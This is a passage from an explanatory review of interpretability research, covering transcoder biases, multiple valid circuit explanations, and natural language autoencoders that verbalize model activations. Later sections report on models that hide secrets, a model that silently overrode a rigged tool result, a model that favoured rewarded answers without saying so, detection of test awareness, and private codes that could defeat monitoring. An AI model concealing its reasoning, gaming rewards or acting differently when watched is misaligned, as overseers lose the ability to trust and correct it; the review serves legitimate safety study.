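to the training loss, where λ and c are constants and ‖W‖ is the length of everything the feature writes, with the vectors for all layers joined into one. Suppose a two-step computation requires a vector of length 1 at each of two layers. The transcoder can use one feature for each step, or a single early feature that writes both vectors. By Pythagoras's theorem, the joined vector has length √(1² + 1²) = √2. With a, c and λ all equal to 1, the costs are:

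| How the transcoder reproduces the two steps | Active features | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One feature for each step | 2 | 2 × tanh(1) ≈ 1.52 |
| One early feature that writes to both layers | 1 | tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89 |

For N steps, the penalty on separate features is N × tanh(1), which grows with N, while the penalty on a single feature is tanh(√N), which never exceeds 1. If both reproduce the outputs equally well, training favours the single feature.

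Adding the vector lengths from each layer, instead of joining the vectors and taking one length, would remove the advantage that comes from the square root. But the penalty for the single feature would be tanh(2) ≈ 0.96, still much less than 1.52, because tanh levels off. A penalty that counts active features has the same bias, since it is always lower for one feature than for two.

This shortcut, a table of memorised combinations, needs a feature for each combination, and the number of combinations doubles with every additional yes-or-no input. The penalty doesn't count features that are inactive on a given input, but the transcoder has a limited number of features. Complete collapse is therefore much easier in a network with 16 possible inputs than in a language model.

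The evidence from language models is indirect and, according to the 2026 paper, preliminary. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

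The two kinds of transcoder also produced conflicting graphs of how Gemma 2 continues a widely used software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation, while the single-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a made-up licence that the model could not have memorised. This suggests that the cross-layer graph left out something the model uses. But nobody knows the model's actual mechanism, and the single-layer transcoders could have introduced structure that the model doesn't have.

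Results from a larger model are less lopsided. Zhuo and colleagues found that early layers of Qwen3-8B received more active features than their reconstruction difficulty would predict, which fits the theory. But the middle layers received the most, and only the last layers had almost none. These counts show where a transcoder's features are, but they can't establish whether it has skipped a step.

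The replacement and completeness scores don't reveal the problem either. A transcoder that reproduces every MLP output perfectly has no error nodes, so it scores 1 on both, even if it computes those outputs in a completely different way from the model. A missing step in a cross-layer graph is therefore weak evidence that the model skips that step. In the Dallas example, the Texas step appeared despite the pressure to remove it, and the Sacramento swap supports it independently. The direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" could be a real shortcut in Claude, but a cross-layer transcoder would also produce it if it merged part of the route through Texas into a single step.

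## Can different explanations fit the same network equally well?

Two kinds of transcoder produced conflicting graphs of how Gemma 2 continues a software licence, and nobody can say which graph is right because nobody knows the model's real mechanism. In a small enough network, researchers can list every candidate explanation and count how many pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria researchers use to accept it.

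### One truth table, two algorithms

Exclusive-or (XOR) takes two yes-or-no inputs and outputs "yes" when exactly one of them is "yes". One way to compute it is "A or B, but not both". Another is "A without B, or B without A". With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the two algorithms have these intermediate values:

| A | B | A or B | Both | A without B | B without A | Output of either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
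| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms always give the same output but compute different intermediate values. When both inputs are 1, "A or B" and "both" are 1, while "A without B" and "B without A" are 0. Looking for these values inside a network ought to show which algorithm it uses.

Neurons have continuous activations, so an analyst has to decide which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron computes A + B for binary inputs A and B, so that its values for the four possible inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2. With a threshold between 0 and 1, the analyst finds a neuron for "A or B", and with a threshold between 1 and 2, a neuron for "A and B", though each label fits the neuron on all four inputs.

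### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then explained it in two ways. A circuit-first search finds a part of the network that computes XOR and then interprets that part. An algorithm-first search starts with an algorithm and looks for a part of the network that might implement it.

The circuit-first search tested every possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. A program then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, as in the A + B example. It found an average of about 536 consistent labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

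The algorithm-first search tested only two algorithms, although 56 formulas of the permitted depth compute XOR. It matched each algorithm's intermediate values with groups of neurons and swapped activations between runs, as in an interchange intervention. For 159 of these matches, every swap had the effect that the algorithm predicted, and the 159 included matches for both algorithms.

The totals overstate the number of different explanations because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in a different group of neurons as a conflicting explanation, and a circuit with one more connection as a new circuit. But both algorithms succeeded, which is a real conflict under any counting method.

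As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit-first figures are underestimates, because the search skipped circuits that used most of the network.

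Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. This gives some hope that language models, which use the same parts for many tasks, also have fewer explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

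### Circuits that hardly overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small repeatedly for circuits that perform the name task, in which the model has to choose Mary over John. The model has about 32,500 connections between its components. When they penalised the search for reusing connections from a circuit it had already found, they obtained two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. After 20 searches, only 11 of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them, although the circuits' average accuracy was 99.6%. The overlap between pairs of circuits was also low on eight other benchmark tasks, at between 5% and 11%.

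Chen and colleagues prove that alternative explanations of the same network exist under fairly mild assumptions, because many different sets of contributions can add up to nearly the same result. For example, if 20 connections each add 1 to the correct name's lead, and a lead of 5 is enough, then any five of them make a working circuit, and there are 15,504 ways to choose five.

Chen and colleagues believe that these alternatives are all active in normal operation, unlike the backup heads that start copying names only after an ablation. Their own results make this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. An independent second circuit should have kept the model working. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of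 the network is inactive.

They also found a circuit of three connections that was right 86.7% of the time on its own. It runs from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. Wang and colleagues had listed this head among those that make the right answer less likely in the full model. In the small circuit, the head may lower the score of every name it finds, and lower the repeated name's score twice, which would leave the other name ahead. If so, the circuit uses a different algorithm from the one Wang and colleagues proposed.

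### Are the alternatives interchangeable?

Makou and colleagues think circuits can look different and still do the same thing. They studied a copying task in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. The model reads a sequence of words, then some distracting words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to supply the next word. They varied how common the words were and ran the ACDC search three times for each model in each of five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

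In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same condition. Yet in every model, a circuit's accuracy on test data from another run was within about 2% of its accuracy on data from its own run. Connections found for only one range of word frequencies helped 81–97% as much on the other ranges as on that one. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

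To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In those six, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a different conclusion about GPT-2 small and the name task. Mahale mainly varied the analyst's choices, such as the search method, the ablation and the measure of success, rather than the inputs. All the options came from published software or papers. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the rules Mahale had fixed in advance. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

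A program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers were most involved and how many components took part. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to many components, mostly in early layers. The next most common (28%) attributed it to a few components, mostly in late layers. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only the layers named in their statements, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits.

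Mahale also measured whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right. The pairs agreed on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale therefore rejects the idea that these circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

The pooled figure is weak evidence for that because it includes circuits that do no better than guessing between two names, and these aren't alternative ways of choosing the right one. Average accuracy ranged from 51% for some circuit sizes to 95% for others, and about a third of the circuits had only ten connections. Just over half of the pool came from a measure called comprehensiveness, which scores a circuit by how much worse the model does without it, so these circuits need not work on their own.

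Mahale's better evidence is that kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, including those with high accuracy. Accurate circuits mostly agree because they are mostly right, but they make errors on different sentences.

The results of Makou and colleagues are compatible with this. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples, which is roughly what unrelated errors would produce and so is not strong evidence of a shared computation. The circuits' average accuracy was between 88% and 96%. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time, with unrelated errors, will agree on 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 79% of examples, and at 96% accuracy they will agree on about 92%.

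The transfer tests are more convincing, but they show only that the circuits do the task about equally well, not that they carry out the same steps. Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts with rare and common words, and in the four larger models the answer followed the swap at least 94% of the time. They did this in the full model, so it is good evidence that the model copies rare and common words the same way, but not that every extracted circuit does.

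In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested the narrower question of whether separate parts of one group of neurons can each change an answer. Yavuz gave Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, and patched 12 neurons with their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, Simba, to the right one, Scar. Patching 12 random neurons never did this.

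Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer's lead was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, but arithmetic makes the pattern plausible. If 12 neurons each reduce the lead by 1, overturning a lead of 4.5 takes five neurons, and many pairs of such groups share no neuron. Overturning a lead of 7.5 takes eight, and any two groups of eight out of 12 must share at least four. The same neurons can therefore seem replaceable or indispensable depending on the size of the lead. The experiment measures whether a subset can cause one particular error, and two subsets that both cause it may do quite different things in a normal run.

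### Aligning any algorithm with a network

An algorithm-first search becomes much more permissive if the analyst can freely choose how the network encodes the algorithm's variables. To swap a variable between runs, the analyst uses an alignment map to convert a layer's activations into new numbers, some of which stand for the variable. The analyst then replaces those numbers and converts the result back into activations. Most researchers use linear maps, which find directions such as the one for the position signal in GPT-2. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the maps don't have to be linear.

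They prove that a perfect map exists between a network and *any* algorithm for the task it solves, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- every layer has, for each possible output, some activations that would produce it;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

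XOR is an example of how the map itself can produce a good fit. If the hidden activations differ for all four inputs, they identify the input, so a flexible map can assign them the correct value of any intermediate variable, such as "A or B". Suppose an experimenter runs the network on (1, 1) and replaces "A or B" with its value from (0, 0). Now "A or B" is 0 and "both" is 1. No input produces this combination, so the map can convert it back into any activations, including ones that make the network output 0, as the algorithm predicts. A different map can do the same for "A without B, or B without A". Both algorithms get perfect scores because the maps are so flexible.

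Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. On the name task, flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a map. In another experiment, where a small network had to compare pairs of inputs, accuracy for one of the three algorithms stayed near 50%, apparently because the maps were not powerful enough.

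Restricting the maps to linear ones makes the test meaningful again, because it can then fail. In the largest Pythia model tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly along with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only after full training. But this restriction assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even these maps may partly learn the task themselves.

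Another safeguard is to test the maps on new material. The flexible maps failed on sentences with names absent from their training data, but the linear direction for the position signal in GPT-2 kept working with new names and sentence templates. Analysts could also prefer simpler maps, since the maps needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh simplicity against accuracy.

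### Findings in untrained networks

A network with random weights is a useful control because it has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced two tests, one that scrambles a network's weights and one that scrambles the labels. In the second, researchers train one network on the real labels and another on shuffled ones, then compare their heat maps. If the maps look alike, they cannot be showing what the first network learned about how images relate to labels.

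In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied a similar control to sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reproduce a layer's activations instead of predicting an MLP's output from its input. An automated pipeline describes what each autoencoder feature responds to and scores the description. In many settings, the scores for Pythia models with random weights were similar to those for trained ones. This is probably because a random network still receives real text, and different words produce different activations. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "Texas" even in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks and measuring how abstract the features are.

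*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon's brain scan. It notes reports that feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses have produced similar false discoveries in random networks. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternative accounts of the computation.

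If an explanation scores just as high on a random, untrained network as on the trained one, its score is no evidence of a learned mechanism. The explanation can still be true of the random network, which does respond differently to "Texas" and "Ohio".

Comparing selected neurons with random ones in the same trained network is a weaker control. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to new questions. Yet replacing the neurons' activations with those from a different capital question had almost no effect, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The model depends on these neurons, but there is no evidence that they carry information about a particular city.

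### Living with several explanations, or choosing one

One response is that several descriptions can be true at once. Méloux and colleagues point to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities but predict the same results. Some of the multiplicity in neural networks is harmless in a similar way. The neuron that computes A + B carries both "A or B" and "A and B". Claims that two different circuits are each sufficient are also compatible, as they are for the two components of max(a, b).

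This response works less well for claims about which steps a network takes. Since both XOR algorithms passed every swap, either the network runs both, perhaps in different neurons, or the test is too weak to distinguish them. Either way, the result doesn't justify giving "A or B, but not both" as a full account of how the network works. The statements in Mahale's study create the same problem in practice. An engineer who wanted to change how GPT-2 chooses a name would start in the early layers after reading one statement and in the late layers after reading another.

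Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic view, in which an explanation only has to support prediction or control. Several explanations can then be equally good even if none describes the mechanism accurately.

Others would choose the simplest explanation. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity could not single out one explanation, and they ask why one additional node should disqualify an otherwise good candidate. The simplest explanation can also be a poor guide to the full model. The three-connection circuit for the name task is about as simple as a circuit can be, yet the model still scores at least 99.8% after any one of its connections is removed. In transcoders, the pressure to use few active features favours showing a memorised answer over the model's real steps.

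Requiring an explanation to account for more of the model's behaviour seems to help more. This requirement exposed the flexible alignment maps and reduced the number of explanations for the small networks that computed several gates. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-2 with a search method called Edge Pruning. The least similar pair of circuits it found shared 6% of their connections when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary.

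That is still far from a unique circuit. Makou and colleagues recommend running a search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select, but the result depends on how much agreement is required. In their largest model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, while those found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it.

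## Can a language model put activations into words?

Once researchers agree on which part of a network matters, they still have to work out what it represents. People labelled features by hand for attribution graphs, but this is too slow for millions of features. Researchers have therefore used language models, first to label single neurons and more recently to describe whole activations in prose.

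### Labels for neurons

In automatic labelling, a language model does what a person would do: it reads passages on which a neuron fires strongly and writes down what they have in common. To score the label, a model that sees only the label predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each word of other text, and a program compares the predictions with the real activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* traces the procedure to 2023, when Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to neurons in GPT-2.

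Bills and colleagues noted that an explanation can score highly even if it describes something that merely accompanies what the neuron responds to. For example, if a neuron fires on "Dallas", "Houston" and "El Paso", the labels "Texas" and "large cities in the southern United States" both fit. Testing the neuron on "Atlanta" would help tell them apart, because only the second label predicts that it will fire.

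The score also doesn't measure what happens after the neuron fires. Suppose two neurons have an activation of 1 on people's names and 0 on everything else. The first adds 2 to the logit for repeating the name, and the second subtracts 2. The label "people's names" predicts both neurons' activations perfectly, although the neurons have opposite effects. GPT-2's circuit for choosing a name contains some attention heads that raise the name's logit and others that lower it.

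### Asking questions about an activation

An activation verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers that answer questions. Their oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra weights. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens for the activations, followed by a question, such as whether a film review is positive. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds each activation v to the residual stream h at its placeholder:

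h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle can accept activations of different sizes from different layers.

Training requires questions with known answers, and Karvonen and colleagues used about a million of them. Some ask about instructions that an assistant received, such as what tone to adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest ask for up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, and can be made from any text.

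They then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. The word wasn't in the prompt, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from a model with a secret. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On models that followed hidden encoded instructions, its lead was smaller, at 59% to 52%. For one of the three kinds of secret, it did worse than a method that needs no access to activations, such as having the model complete a sentence beginning "The secret is".

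An oracle may also produce a plausible answer from the question without using the activation, for example when a researcher asks whether a model represents the user as a Russian speaker. And it can only answer questions that researchers think to ask.

### Rebuilding the activation from the text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the activation, z the text and AR(z) the rebuilt version, training minimises the average squared error:

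L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error is 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7.

Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense, because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to reconstruct the activations from the lists. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

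The next stage of training used reinforcement learning. The verbalizer sampled descriptions of an activation and got a higher reward when the reconstructor's error was smaller. The reconstructor learned by ordinary regression, and a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to its initial style. The finished NLAs had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early runs without a warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE rose. The two parts could also develop a private code, in which ordinary words have hidden meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the warm start has a drawback too, because the verbalizer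 learned to write about thinking from a model that had no access to the activations.

### Three cases from Claude

The first case used the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", from the earlier study of how Claude plans rhymes. At the line break, the NLA's description of an activation in Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

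The edit worked about half the time. A strong enough edit eliminated "rabbit", but some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one had no effect. The same replacement worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

In the second case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and gone back to it. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem and that the model drew on them more strongly than on the tool's result. The descriptions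 mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

The third case concerned early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, the descriptions named the eventual language well before the answer and almost never named other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

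The language case is probably the most useful of the three. The NLA suggested a cause that nobody had thought to ask about, and the researchers could check it in the training data without relying on the description.

### Invented details

Verbalizers also confabulate, meaning they write fluent claims that the model's input or computation doesn't support. The descriptions of the rabbit couplet quoted an introductory line that didn't exist. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentions.

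Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the input text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the text. The rate of false claims stayed about the same through training, even as the reconstructions improved.

One way to check a claim is to see whether it also appears in the descriptions of nearby tokens, since repeated claims were more likely to be true. Another is to delete the claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but the results were too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true.

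These checks cover only claims about the input. Nobody can look up whether a model privately suspected a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such claims indirectly. They described the activations at 50 random tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation as "aware" if any description referred to a test. In ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of conversations counted as aware, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In ordinary coding sessions, 4% counted as aware. When the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, the share of aware conversations fell or stayed the same.

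The percentages aren't calibrated, so a figure of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If they sampled 50 tokens per conversation and each description had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test, about 39% of conversations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would count as aware. The method also misses some cases. In an evaluation that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions of the neighbouring tokens didn't mention this suspicion.

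### Identifying an activation without describing its role

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that reconstructing an activation well from a description is the wrong kind of evidence that the description explains it. Suppose a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to locate the activation, in which case deleting the second would not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing the second claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only if the new words changed the reconstructed activation. A description can therefore score well by identifying the right activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does.

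Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related point. Suppose a rule σ swaps "rewarded" and "penalised" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. With AV for the verbalizer, the two swaps cancel:

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

The reconstruction score is the same, but a reader would now believe the opposite of what the descriptions originally meant. Training can produce something similar. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started an NLA on implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

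One reply is that edited descriptions change behaviour in the way their meaning predicts. In the rabbit case, the edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, but another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoids this problem. They gave Opus 4.6 a prompt in which even numbers earn a reward and the user asks for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and added the resulting difference to the activation, odd answers became more common. The behaviour was fragile, though, and didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

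*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that such experiments show a causal link between the activation and the choice. But the activation could encode a belief about rewards, the instructions in the prompt or a leaning towards certain answers, and the edit might have the same effect in all three cases. The evidence about test awareness is similarly ambiguous, because an activation that encoded the formatting of benchmark questions would also change when the prompts became more realistic.

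The argument seems right about the reconstruction score, though it doesn't show that the descriptions are usually false. Denamganaï measured how much the descriptions help a reader choose between true and false accounts. The test used 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of some aspect of it, then up to eight false versions with one or two claims changed, for example from a "reality-shifting" adventure to a "time-traveling" one. Another language model read the NLA's description and picked an account.

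Readers can spot some true accounts without any evidence, so Denamganaï measured how much of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score the description closed. For Qwen, accuracy was 0.56 without the right description and 0.615 with it, a gain of 0.055/0.44, or about 12%. The gain was about 25% for Gemma and 92–100% for a reader with the transcript. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen. Some of the detail may be missing from the activation itself, since one activation near the end of a conversation need not contain everything in it.

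### Do verbalizers reveal more than the input text?

An accurate description may still reveal nothing new about the model. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared verbalizers with a language model that read only the original text, using questions about simple facts such as a country's currency. For Llama 3.1, the text-only model and a verbalizer trained on questions about activations were both right 64% of the time. For Ministral, the text-only model was right 68% of the time and the verbalizer 61%. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input from the activations. Answers based on this recovered text were about as accurate as the trained verbalizer's on most tasks. A verbalizer could therefore get these scores by recovering the question and answering it from its own knowledge.

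To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and taught facts about them to a target model but not to the verbalizer. When the facts matched what the names suggested, the verbalizer gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it was right 3% of the time. It scored zero on all six kinds of question when the names and attributes were wholly fictional.

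They also tried the reverse, training only the verbalizer on the facts. The verbalizer then answered correctly 12–45% of the time, even though the target model had no information about these people. Chance may account for part of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the result shows that an answer about an activation can come from the verbalizer's own training.

Karvonen and colleagues' oracle, however, recovered secret words that it could not have known from its own training. It started from the original model, before that model was taught a secret. The two studies used different training data and different kinds of hidden knowledge. Together, they suggest that verbalizers can sometimes read information that is neither in the prompt nor in their own memory, but often fail to.

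In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested a case where the information is in the text but the model doesn't report it well. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions therefore brought out knowledge that Qwen had trouble reporting. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone, so a stronger reader could have found the same information there.

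### Blind spots and training for accuracy

A standard NLA reads one layer at one token, so it may miss information at other layers or tokens. For six of the models with secret words, Bazzani and Mossing found that activations from earlier layers revealed the word more reliably than those from the layer used in training. Giving the verbalizer 28 layers at once improved recovery of these words.

More training didn't improve the NLA's scores on every test. In one test, Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen answered the last question wrongly, a judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the square had caused the error. The researchers could check the judge's decision because they had also run the question without the misleading square. Scores on this test stopped improving after the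 first 100 training steps, and none of the changes to the NLA raised them.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's results suggest that, at least for two other models, the activations contain this information but the verbalizer's descriptions omit it. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, yet the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

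Longer training can make this worse. All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores rose at first, but the scores for identifying a book's period and for naming a plausible method on maths problems later fell, even as the reconstructions kept improving. We would expect this if the reward favours details that help rebuild the activation over those a reader wants to know.

Bazzani and Mossing then added 50 steps at the end of training in which a judge model compared each description with the text and rewarded true claims. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, but less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a passage about a Korean language programme that mentioned Cornell, the ordinary NLA's description included false references to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while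 the description from the NLA supervised throughout referred to an "academic event" in a "likely university setting".

This reward can't correct confabulations about the model's thinking, because the judge is instructed not to reward or penalize claims it can't check, including claims about the model's inner state.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a model to reconstruct the source text from one activation. They sampled several reconstructions and rewarded those that preserved names and numbers and allowed another model to answer questions about the text. The best version of the model beat the strongest earlier method by 17.1 percentage points on general meaning and 9.3 points on details. However, the share of highly repetitive outputs from that version rose from 1.5% to 37%, and the same language model supplied the training rewards and graded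 the final answers. The method is also meant only to recover the target model's input, so better scores don't show that it describes what the target model did with that input.

### Looking for reasoning inside a single pass

Models often do better on hard problems when they write out a chain of thought before answering. If they also reason within a single forward pass, a verbalizer might reveal steps missing from the text. Researchers tested this in 2026 with 907 competition maths problems, about 600 from US middle-school contests and 300 from Hungarian high-school ones. Ten problems served as worked examples in the prompt. The prompt stated each remaining problem five times, which improved accuracy slightly, and the model had to answer immediately.

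The test used publicly available NLAs for Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion), and an activation oracle for Qwen3 (8 billion). Each NLA received one activation, but not the problem or the answer. The activation was taken just before the answer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

Five runs of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description on whether it revealed:

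- the problem;
- the correct answer;
- the model's actual answer;
- the method;
- the intermediate values;
- a coherent line of reasoning;
- the mistake behind a wrong answer.

The possible grades were absent, spurious, ambiguous, lax and strict. "Lax" meant that the reading was reasonably clear but left some room for disagreement, and "strict" meant that it left none.

Without written steps, Gemma solved only 15% of the problems and Llama 18%. The researchers therefore focused on the 123 easiest, those that Claude Opus 4.5 estimated a typical entrant in a selective US high-school contest could solve within a minute. Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of these, and Qwen2.5 solved 39.

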